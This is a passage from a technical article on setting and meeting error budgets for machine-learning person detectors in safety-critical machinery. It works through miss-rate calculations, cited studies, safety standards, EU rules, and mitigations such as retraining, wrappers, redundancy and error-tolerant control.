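| Typical miss rate halved to 0.05% | 0.0025 | 0.0205 | 95.1% |
| Corner-case miss rate halved to 10% | 0.0020 | 0.0109 | 90.8% |

When corner cases make up 10% of demands, halving the typical miss rate lowers the total miss rate by 2%, and halving the corner-case miss rate lowers it by 48%. The two improvements are equally effective when corner cases make up about 0.5% of demands. Below that share, halving the typical miss rate lowers the total more.

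Even at a 10% corner-case share, there is one reason to reduce the typical miss rate. If nothing intercepts misses, the classifier has to meet the budget alone, and typical misses currently leave room for a corner-case miss rate of only 0.1%. Halving the typical rate would raise that limit to 0.55%. The measured corner-case rate is 20%, about 36 times higher, so the classifier is unlikely to meet the budget unless something else intercepts its misses.

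### From a single image to the hazard

The cell's miss rates are for whole entries. Developers more often know the rate at which a network misses an object in a single image, and they have to work out what that rate means for the hazard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft emergency braking system.

The system uses a camera on the aircraft to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing and alerts the crew when they approach a restricted area. It can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the alert. The pilots are expected to see the signs themselves, so a malfunction of the alert counts as "minor", and aviation guidance allows it a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

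The top event in Pai's fault tree is the malfunctioning alert. Its causes include a faulty warning display, random hardware failures and a malfunction of the braking controller, which may come from the sign detector. The tree follows usual practice in omitting errors in conventional software, but departs from it by including the detector's errors. An earlier case study of the same system allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs. Pai states the resulting limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, but it is effectively a limit per sign.

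The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p,

P(sign missed) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

This reaches the limit at p = 0.124. Pai adds a margin and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which gives a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000, of missing a sign.

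The margin also determines the size of the test. To keep the difference between measured and true error below ε, except with probability δ, the number of independent images must be at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001, which requires 26,393 images. The formula is conservative because it holds for any distribution of the data, and Pai notes that other methods could need fewer images.

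Requiring only five hits to confirm a sign would allow the network to miss about 17% of images, but would also make the system more likely to report a sign that isn't there. Pai has not yet included false detections and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic.

A larger problem is the assumption that the images are independent. Pai gives a taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, a detection distance of at most 85 metres, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s². The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. Twelve images in that time are about a tenth of a second apart, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next.

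Pai concedes that the images are correlated, but argues that the formula serves only to set requirements, which engineers must verify with real, correlated sequences. This is acceptable if they verify the limit per sign as well as the limit per image, because a network can meet the per-image limit and fail the per-sign limit. Suppose 1% of signs are hard to see and the network misses them in 60% of images, while it misses the others in 9.5%. The average miss rate is 10% per image, but the system misses about 0.67% of signs, 33 times the limit. If all 12 images of a sign gave the same result, the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the limit.

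Testing the limit per sign is much harder. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs, engineers would need about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss. A set of 26,393 images contains only about 2,200 complete 12-image sequences.

### When the measured error rate stops applying

The budget also assumes that the measured miss rates stay valid in operation. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, calculated what can happen if they don't. In their simulation, a robot moves across a grid while another robot may cross its path. A neural network uses the other robot's position and movement to predict whether the two will collide. The first robot waits if the network predicts a collision and otherwise moves on.

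Fan and Lin measured the network's error rates and entered them into a Markov chain, a model that describes a process as a series of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A program then calculated the probability of completing a move without a collision. They repeated the calculation with error rates measured after the inputs had changed:

| | Before the change | After the change |
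|---|---|---|
| Collisions that the network missed | 10 of 210 (4.8%) | 1,200 of 1,300 (92.3%) |
| False alarms | 290 of 2,290 (12.7%) | 200 of 1,200 (16.7%) |
| Calculated probability of a safe move | 93.5% | 78.8% |

The probability of a safe move fell by about 15 percentage points, and the risk of a collision more than tripled. The fall was no larger because, in the model, the other robot is on a collision course in only a fifth of moves, so most moves are safe even with a network that misses almost everything. Both figures come from probabilities calculated for a simulated robot.

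The change in the data was extreme because Fan and Lin had deliberately trained the network on inputs from a tiny region around a single point. But the calculation may understate the loss of safety in one respect. Collisions made up 8% of the first sample and 52% of the second, but the model uses the same 25% probability in both cases that a robot that appears is on a collision course. The calculated loss therefore comes only from the error rates. If dangerous encounters had also become more frequent, as the second sample suggests, the loss would have been larger.

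Operators could easily overlook such a decline because the system would have seemed slightly more efficient. The robot waited less often, which cut the expected time per move by about 5%. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. In a longer simulation with uniformly distributed inputs, the unchanged network was right 68.6% of the time, and its average safety was 78.6%. Random guessing was right 50.1% of the time but made the robot wait more often, and its average safety was higher, at 81.2%. Retraining the network during operation raised average safety to 90.5%, just above the target of 90%.

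A change in typical demands could have a similar effect in the cell. If new work clothes raised the miss rate for upright technicians from 0.1% to 5%, and corner cases made up 10% of demands, the overall miss probability would rise to 0.065. The required catch rate would then be 98.5%, and more than two thirds of the misses would occur on typical demands.

### Does an error rate belong in a failure budget?

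All these calculations treat a classifier's error rate like the failure probability of a relay, although IEC 61508 reserves failure probabilities for hardware. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same restriction in the car standard ISO 26262. According to Pai, aviation guidelines for software intentionally avoid failure probabilities.

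Braband and Schäbe propose an exception for machine learning. They argue that functional safety requires predictable behaviour and that a learned model is predictable only statistically, so its errors should take up part of the budget for random failures.

The objection to giving a miss a probability is that a trained classifier isn't random, since it always gives the same image the same answer. On this view, a miss is a design fault, which engineers should find and remove. Giving it a probability could encourage them to leave a known fault in place because the total is still within budget.

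Pai accepts that a fixed network's errors are systematic but replies, as Zhao and colleagues do, that the randomness lies in which inputs arrive. This reply is sound only if the classifier does not change and, as Pai notes, the distribution of inputs remains stable for as long as the probability is supposed to apply. The test demands must also come from that distribution, or the engineers must know how to reweight them.

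Even when these conditions hold, the result is an average over all demands. Suppose one demand in a thousand involves a technician in a reflective apron and the classifier always misses her. This adds 0.001 to the average, which equals the error budget. If the classifier recognised everyone else, it would meet its target while giving this technician no protection.

Leaving the error rate out would be worse. The cell's fault tree would then contain only hardware failures, which total 0.0008, while the function would fail on about 2.2% of demands if 10% of them were corner cases and nothing intercepted the misses. Including the error rate therefore makes sense as a check on whether the classifier can be good enough on average. Engineers still have to look for groups of inputs that the classifier always gets wrong, and they should not ignore one they find, even if the total is within the budget.

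### What standards and machinery rules require

The main standards leave developers to work out a tolerable error rate for the classifier itself. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still the published one in mid-November 2026. Genorma's catalogue entry for the software part, *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, shows that voting on the third edition closed on 13 November and that the edition was still in development. Its entries for the other two main parts, *IEC 61508-1 ED3* and *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, show the same stage.

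The 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Read broadly, this entry would count against the cell's classifier, whose error budget lies in the SIL 2 range. Braband and Schäbe think the entry concerns only systems that use AI to respond to their own faults, whereas a classifier that detects people is part of the intended function.

The new edition clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component achieves, a measure of confidence that the component is free of systematic faults. It also adds requirements on common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several channels. Both changes matter for a classifier, because a low measured error rate does not show that its developers have controlled systematic faults, and a difficult input can make several channels fail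 at once.

Relying on past operation instead would require at least 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, according to Braband and Schäbe. A single cell would need 342 years to reach the SIL 1 minimum. With one entry a year, those hours would include only 342 demands, and the rest of the time would provide no evidence about misses.

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, the car standard for harm that occurs without a fault, requires developers to decide what residual risk is acceptable, for example by comparison with a competent human driver, and to turn this into measurable targets for each class of scenario (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*).

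ISO 26262 gives less weight to hazards in rare situations, which matters for corner cases. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a hands-off driving function that activates on roads it wasn't designed for. A severe injury is possible, but the situation is so rare that the hazard receives no integrity level. Under ISO 21448, developers still have to assess the residual risk, because rarity alone doesn't exempt a hazard.

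ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system, link each one to requirements for the data, and analyse possible errors and their causes. They also have to monitor the system in operation and approve it again after any change. Reapproval suits the budget calculation because a measured error rate applies only to the version tested.

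Abbaspour and colleagues use the example of a network that judges whether a car is on a suitable road. It must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At the minimum rate of five outputs per second, it produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would mean 1,800 wrong outputs. A network with that many could meet both limits only if the wrong outputs came in long runs, such as a single run of six minutes. Their example of an overall target is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. If each could lead to an undesired event, the rest of the system would have to catch 99.9% of them.

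The cell is subject to machinery rules instead. For machine control systems, the counterpart of IEC 61508 is IEC 62061. IEC published the current edition in 2021, amended it in 2024, and put a second amendment to a final vote that ended on 16 January 2026. The new EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so the Machinery Directive of 2006 remained in force in late 2026.

Legal commentators disagree about how the regulation treats learned models. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) states that all machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requirement covers only systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, meaning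 those that continue to learn in use. The second reading is closer to the wording of the regulation, which Gowling WLG also quotes.

The cell's classifier no longer learns after delivery, so it would fall into the second category, which includes devices that detect people. In this category, the manufacturer needs an outside assessment only if it has not fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that support EU law. Wolny and colleagues warn that an assessment may be necessary if no such standard exists for the product. They also criticise the lack of a structured argument that meeting the legal requirements makes a machine safe. They recommend a safety case, which links each safety claim to evidence and assumptions, but note that machine builders rarely write one.

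Wolny and colleagues wrote before the EU changed its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. Under the original text, a person detector that needed an outside assessment would have counted as a high-risk AI system. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable rules for such systems. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, the Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, criticises the lack of equivalent obligations in the Machinery Regulation on matters such as data governance. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to that regulation. Until then, manufacturers have to justify figures such as the cell's budget of 0.001 mainly through their own risk assessment and the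 general safety requirements for machinery.

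## Closing the gap: fewer errors or more tolerance

With corner cases at 10% of demands, the classifier in the automated cell misses 2.09% of all demands, while its error budget is 0.1%. Meeting that budget requires eliminating about 95% of the misses. Engineers can train the classifier to miss fewer demands, or change the rest of the system so that a miss no longer leaves a person next to a moving robot. Most engineers start with the classifier, because retraining requires no new hardware.

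### Retraining on corner cases

The engineers collect labelled examples of the kinds of people the classifier overlooks and retrain it. Because some images don't show whether anyone is there, even perfect training would probably leave a corner-case miss rate of 5%. The overall miss probability would then be 0.59%, still six times the budget. A more realistic aim is to halve the corner-case miss rate to 10%, which would give an overall miss probability of 1.09%.

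Reducing errors mainly requires more data, since halving the miss rate may take about four times as many rare examples. The engineers also need fresh demands for the next test, and 20 misses in 200 would still leave an upper bound of about 14% on the miss rate.

Retraining can also move errors to other inputs. If the typical miss rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the overall miss probability would be 1.45% instead of 1.09%.

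Giving dangerous errors more weight in training does not guarantee that the model avoids them. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019), O'Brien, Goble and colleagues trained a network by trial and error to move a simulated robot to a goal without hitting a passing obstacle. The network lost 50 points for a collision and earned 30 for reaching the goal, yet the robot collided in 5.47% of 100,000 test runs. O'Brien and colleagues trace the failures to timing, and the network had no clock input, so adding one might have helped more than raising the penalty.

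### Narrowing the operating conditions

If the classifier can't learn to detect people behind pallets, the plant can remove the pallets. Suppose half of the corner-case demands involve someone hidden behind a pallet, with a miss rate of 30%, and the other half involve someone in a low posture, with a miss rate of 10%. Without pallets, the people they hid would become typical demands, and the overall miss probability would fall to about 0.6%. The plant would lose storage space, and the improvement would last only until someone put a pallet back, so a rail that leaves no room for pallets is safer than a sign prohibiting them.

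Some restrictions mostly remove demands that the classifier already handles well. A switch that cuts the power whenever the gate is open protects people who walk in through it, most of whom are easy to see. Suppose that out of every 100 demands, the switch removes 80, all of them typical. The remaining 20 include all 10 corner cases, so the classifier's miss probability per demand rises to 10%. The expected number of misses falls only from 2.09 to 2.01. The switch is still worth having because it doesn't depend on the camera.

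This approach had an early success in O'Brien and colleagues' robot simulation. Collisions had occurred only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches from the robot's base, so the team added a safety function that reduced any goal distance beyond 37.97 inches to that value before the network received it. In 100,000 new runs, the rate of harmful failures fell from 5.47% to 0.007%, or about seven collisions.

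The share of successful runs rose from 90.35% to 95.19%, even though success still meant reaching the original goal. With the nearer goal, the network waited for the obstacle to pass and then moved as far forward as it could, often past the original goal. O'Brien and colleagues do not expect safety functions to increase success in general. They drew the new runs from the same distribution as the old ones, and they could separate safe from dangerous goals with a single number, which a camera image does not provide for a condition such as "hidden behind a pallet".

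The same team predicted how the network would perform under other operating conditions by reweighting the test results from 1,000 small regions. The predictions for four new profiles were within two percentage points of the simulated results. Engineers could use this method to compare possible restrictions before rebuilding anything. But two points is 20 times the cell's error budget, so they would still have to test the restriction they choose.

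### Rejecting doubtful outputs

A wrapper is software that surrounds a classifier and blocks answers that it judges unreliable. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, describe nine ways to build one. A classifier with a wrapper can give a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. If ε is the classifier's original error rate and φ the share of outputs that the wrapper rejects, then

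ε = φ(wrong) + ε(residual)

φ = φ(wrong) + φ(correct)

The wrapper's catch rate is φ(wrong)/ε. The residual error, ε(residual), still reaches the machine, and φ(correct) is the loss of availability from blocking correct answers.

In the cell, a rejection would stop the robot, which is an advantage of machines with a safe state. As Khokhar and colleagues point out, an aircraft can't just stop, so its designers need another response for when the classifier gives no answer.

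An output checker rejects answers with low confidence. It adds little in a two-class problem, because stopping on a rejection has the same effect as answering "person". If the checker requires at least 80% confidence, the robot stops whenever the probability of a person exceeds 20%. Lowering the classifier's threshold from 50% to 20% would do the same. An input checker can achieve more, because it uses a separate model to assess whether the input resembles the training data.

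Khokhar and colleagues tested both kinds of checker and a combination that rejects an output if either check fails. They removed some types of attack or failure from the training data, so those types appeared only in the test. The table shows results for the combination.

| Task and classifier | Errors without wrapper | Residual errors | Outputs rejected | Errors caught | Share of rejections that were errors |
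|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, random forest | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 79% | 44% |
| Network attacks, logistic regression | 24.5% | 1.1% | 76.1% | 96% | 31% |
| Software errors, random forest | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 78% | 52% |
| Leaks in a metro system, random forest | 12.6% | below 0.1% | 12.6% | 99.8% | 99% |

On network attacks, the only wrapper with a catch rate above 95% rejected three quarters of all outputs. The seemingly ideal metro result depends on unknown inputs that were easy to detect. One type of leak was missing from the training data and made up 12% of the test data, which is close to the classifier's error rate. The input checker rejected every unknown input. People in unusual postures are unlikely to be as easy to distinguish from an empty cell.

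Image classifiers were harder to protect. With one common network, the output checker rejected an average of 33% of the images over three datasets, and 5.1% of all images still got a wrong answer. The best catch rate Khokhar and colleagues report for images is almost 90%, on one dataset.

An earlier wrapper, SPROUT, combines nine measures of uncertainty. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, trained it on the mistakes of eight classifiers on 29 datasets and tested it on four others. In one case, it rejected 22.6% of the outputs and caught every error. In another, it caught only half of the errors, and four in ten of the outputs it rejected were correct. Measures that use additional classifiers accounted for 87% of the importance in SPROUT's decisions, while the wrapped classifier's highest probability accounted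 for less than 3%. A good wrapper therefore relies largely on other classifiers, which can fail on the same inputs as the one it wraps.

### A catch rate for corner cases

Almost all of the cell's misses occur on corner cases, so a wrapper that caught 99% of misses on typical demands but 60% of those on corner cases would catch only 62% of misses overall.

The share of unknown inputs rejected varied just as widely in Khokhar and colleagues' experiments. On the three tasks in the table, the random forest's output checker rejected between 0% and 4% of unknown inputs, while an input checker rejected between 82% and 100%. The random forest was usually confident even when it was wrong. An input checker is also a classifier, so engineers need to test it on kinds of corner case missing from its own training data.

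Availability is also hard to predict. In an earlier conference paper, also called *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues set a threshold to reject about 15% of outputs. On the test data, the same rule rejected between 11% and 21% of one classifier's outputs, depending on the task. They warn that a finely tuned wrapper may struggle after even a slight change in the system's behaviour.

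The cell is empty almost all the time, so almost every rejection there is unnecessary. The random forest's wrapper for network attacks rejected about 14% of correct outputs. At that rate, the robot would stand still for a total of 52 days a year. If a wrapper rejected only 0.1% of images, in ten-minute blocks while the sun shone into the camera, the robot would still stop about 53 times a year.

The engineers can reduce this burden by applying the strict check only when someone wants to restart the robot. If that happens 1,000 times a year and the check rejects 14% of the attempts, someone has to look into the cell 140 times. The check would protect a technician whom a colleague has overlooked, but not someone who enters while the robot is running.

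### Why redundancy disappoints

If a second camera with its own classifier is added and the robot stops when either classifier reports a person, both classifiers have to miss the person for the robot to keep moving. If every demand were equally hard, the probability of this would be the square of the miss probability of 0.0209, or 0.00044, which is less than half of the budget.

Suppose instead that the two classifiers fail independently within each group. They both miss a typical demand with probability 0.001² and a corner case with probability 0.2², so the overall probability is

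0.9 · 0.001² + 0.1 · 0.2² ≈ 0.0040

This is four times the budget and nine times the first result.

Eckhardt and Lee described the general effect in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on the input x. If the teams work independently, the probability that two versions fail on the same randomly chosen input is

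E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var[θ(x)]

Here E is the average over the operational profile and Var is the variance. The square of the average is the right answer only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally difficult. In the cell, the square contributes 0.00044 and the variance 0.00356. This happens even if the teams share no ideas or code, as long as they find the same inputs hard.

A more detailed division of the demands raises the estimate further:

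| Groups with different difficulty | One channel | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all demands equally hard | 2.09% | 0.044% | 0.0009% |
| Typical demands and corner cases | 2.09% | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Typical demands, low postures and hidden people | 2.09% | 0.50% | 0.14% |
| Typical demands, readable corner cases and unreadable ones | 2.09% | 0.74% | 0.54% |

In the last row, 5% of corner cases don't show whether anyone is there, and every channel misses them. These cases make up 0.5% of all demands, so adding similar channels cannot reduce the miss probability below 0.5%. The same effect eliminated the safety margin of the six-channel obstacle detector for freight trains.

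Measurements on simple images confirm that joint errors are common. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, ran several small networks on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, misread 0.42% and 0.49% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 0.002% of the digits. They gave the same wrong answer on 0.21%, about 100 times as often.

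Pairing networks of different designs helped little. When Doran and Reif paired the convolutional networks with fully connected ones, which have a simpler structure, joint errors were 27 to 37 times as frequent as they would be if the networks erred independently. This ratio is lower than for two convolutional networks mainly because the fully connected networks made more errors. The two designs still agreed on a wrong digit in 0.17% to 0.25% of cases, about as often as two convolutional networks did.

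The other networks would have caught between 43% and 60% of the first convolutional network's errors if used as monitors, far below 95%. Pairing it with a fully connected network also left about 1.5% of the digits undecided because the two networks disagreed on them.

Doran and Reif also trained two copies of the same network on separate halves of the training data and added their outputs. Together, the two copies classified up to 99.57% of the digits correctly, compared with up to 99.61% for a single network trained on all the data. Splitting the data this way brought no gain in this test, though Doran and Reif see it as a promising direction.

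Khokhar and colleagues' newer wrappers show the same pattern. Two of them, built around different image networks, had residual error rates of 5.1% and 5.6%, and most of their errors were shared. Both were wrong on the same inputs about 4% of the time, 14 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

Redundancy works better when the two channels tend to fail on different demands. A laser scanner measures distance, so darkness and unusual clothing affect it less than they affect a camera. But a pallet can block both sensors, and steam can disturb both. For each corner-case condition, the engineers should therefore check whether the same physical cause would defeat both sensors, and count how often both miss in staged tests. Each added channel also brings its own false alarms, so two cameras that each stop the empty cell 30 times a year will together stop it up to 60 times.

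### Several frames of the same scene

Consecutive frames from one camera are an even weaker form of redundancy. Let θ now be the probability that the classifier misses a person in one frame of a particular scene. If the errors in successive frames of that scene are independent, it misses her in all n frames with a probability, averaged over scenes, of

E[θⁿ]

As n grows, this approaches the share of scenes in which θ is 1, where the classifier never recognises her.

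If the classifier misses people in 30% of corner-case frames, the chance of missing someone in ten independent frames is about 6 in a million. But the average miss rate is also 30% if the classifier never recognises the person in 20% of corner-case entries and misses 12.5% of frames in the others. The chance of missing someone in all ten frames is then 20%, and using a faster camera to capture more frames would not reduce it.

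Showing a network the same image again gives no new information. Doran and Reif presented one image to a network 10,000 times and got the same output every time. Changing the view can help. They took 11 images of the digit 8 that a network had misread and rotated them in one-degree steps. The network recognised each image at some angle, and at about 340° it recognised 10 of the 11.

This is encouraging for using a moving camera or adding a second one on the opposite wall. But Doran and Reif knew that every image showed an 8, whereas a system in operation isn't given the right answer when views conflict. Stopping the cell whenever any view suggests a person gives the most protection, but each additional view adds another chance of a false alarm.

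Many systems use multiple frames for the opposite purpose and respond only after several detections. The rule for taxiing aircraft, for example, requires a sign in at least 6 of 12 images. Waiting for several detections suppresses brief false alarms, such as an insect in front of the lens, but it also discards correct detections when a person is visible for only a few frames. It also delays the response. At ten frames a second, five detections take half a second, during which a robot arm at 2 m/s moves one metre.

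### Controllers that expect perception errors

The remaining option is to accept that perception will sometimes fail and design the machine's movements accordingly. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, do this for a car that follows another at a fixed distance. They don't model the neural network itself, only the errors it produces. In simplified form, the model is

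dx/dt = A·x + B·u

y = C(i)·x + D(i)·ω

u = K(i)·y

Here x is the deviation from the desired distance and speed, u is the acceleration the controller commands, y is the measurement it receives, and ω is random noise. The index i is the state of the perception system, either normal or misdetecting. During a misdetection, the controller receives no distance measurement, only an uncertain estimate of relative speed. The system switches randomly between the two states at known rates. The matrices A and B describe the car's motion, and C and D describe how each perception state affects the measurement.

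The design task is to find a control rule K(i) for each state so that the average squared deviation stays within a limit. Yan and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve before the car drives. The car doesn't have to be controllable during each misdetection, as long as these periods are short and rare enough for the controller to recover between them.

The new controller was compared with a rule-based one, a standard car-following model and a learned controller in 500 simulated runs each. When perception failed about 11% of the time, all four kept the car stable behind a leader driving at constant speed. In the hardest test, where the leader kept changing speed and perception failed about 43% of the time, only the new controller remained stable. The simulations of the others included collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds.

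The result shows how much a controller can gain from allowing for gaps in perception, but the controller was tested with the same error model used to design it. Yan and colleagues concede that the switching rates and the noise must be known in advance, although weather and lighting can change them. They also assume linear motion. A safety function would need a limit on the probability of a collision, whereas theirs is on the average squared deviation.

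Two further assumptions make the method unsuitable for the cell. The first is that the controller can detect a misdetection as it happens, because the control rule changes with the state of the perception system. This is possible in a car when the vehicle ahead vanishes from the data, but the cell's classifier gives the same output for an overlooked technician as for an empty cell. The second is that misdetections are brief. They lasted a quarter of a second on average in the simulation, whereas someone behind a pallet may remain undetected until she moves.

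Another approach is to correct the perception system while it runs, as Fan and Lin did when they retrained their simulated robot's network. This requires frequent examples with known answers, and a cell with one entry a year supplies hardly any. Each correction also creates a new version whose error rates nobody has measured, and a classifier that keeps learning in use would face stricter assessment under the EU Machinery Regulation.

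The cell can tolerate misses in a simpler way. After every restart, the robot could move at no more than 0.25 m/s for ten seconds while a horn sounds. A technician one metre away would have four seconds to step aside or press an emergency stop. With 1,000 restarts a year, this would take up less than three hours of production time. The measure works even if the classifier has missed someone, but it does not help a technician who has fainted. Its catch rate therefore also depends on the kind of corner case.

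### Which combinations reach 95%

The table compares several combinations for the cell, again with invented figures. Hidden people and people in a low posture each make up 5% of demands. Retraining halves the miss rate in both groups and leaves the typical rate unchanged. The laser scanner detects 80% of the people the camera misses and adds ten false stops a year to the current 30.

| Measures | Miss probability | Original misses removed | False stops |
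|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.09% | 0% | 30 a year |
| Second camera with a similar classifier | 0.50% | 76% | Up to 60 a year |
| Wrapper with a catch rate of 79% | 0.44% | 79% | 52 days of standstill a year |
| Retraining and no pallets | 0.35% | 83% | 30 a year |
| Retraining and laser scanner | 0.22% | 90% | 40 a year |
| Retraining, no pallets and laser scanner | 0.07% | 97% | 40 a year |

Only the last combination meets the 0.1% budget. Adding the wrapper to the second camera would give 0.105%, just above the budget, even if the wrapper still caught 79% of the people both cameras had missed. Those are the hardest cases, so it would probably catch fewer.

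The pallets block both the camera and the scanner, so removing them helps both. If the pallets stayed, a catch rate of 80% for the scanner would be optimistic. Combined with retraining, removing them lowers the scanner's required catch rate to 71%.

The engineers still need evidence for that rate. If the scanner does detect 80% of the people whom the camera misses, the engineers need about 100 such misses to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 71%. The retrained classifier misses only one low posture in 20, so collecting 100 misses takes about 2,000 staged demands, or 333 hours at ten minutes each, and a more accurate classifier would need even more demands to produce the same number of misses.

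The successful combination causes ten more false stops a year than the present system. The engineers could make the scanner more sensitive to gain a larger margin, but if that doubled its false stops, the total would rise to 50.
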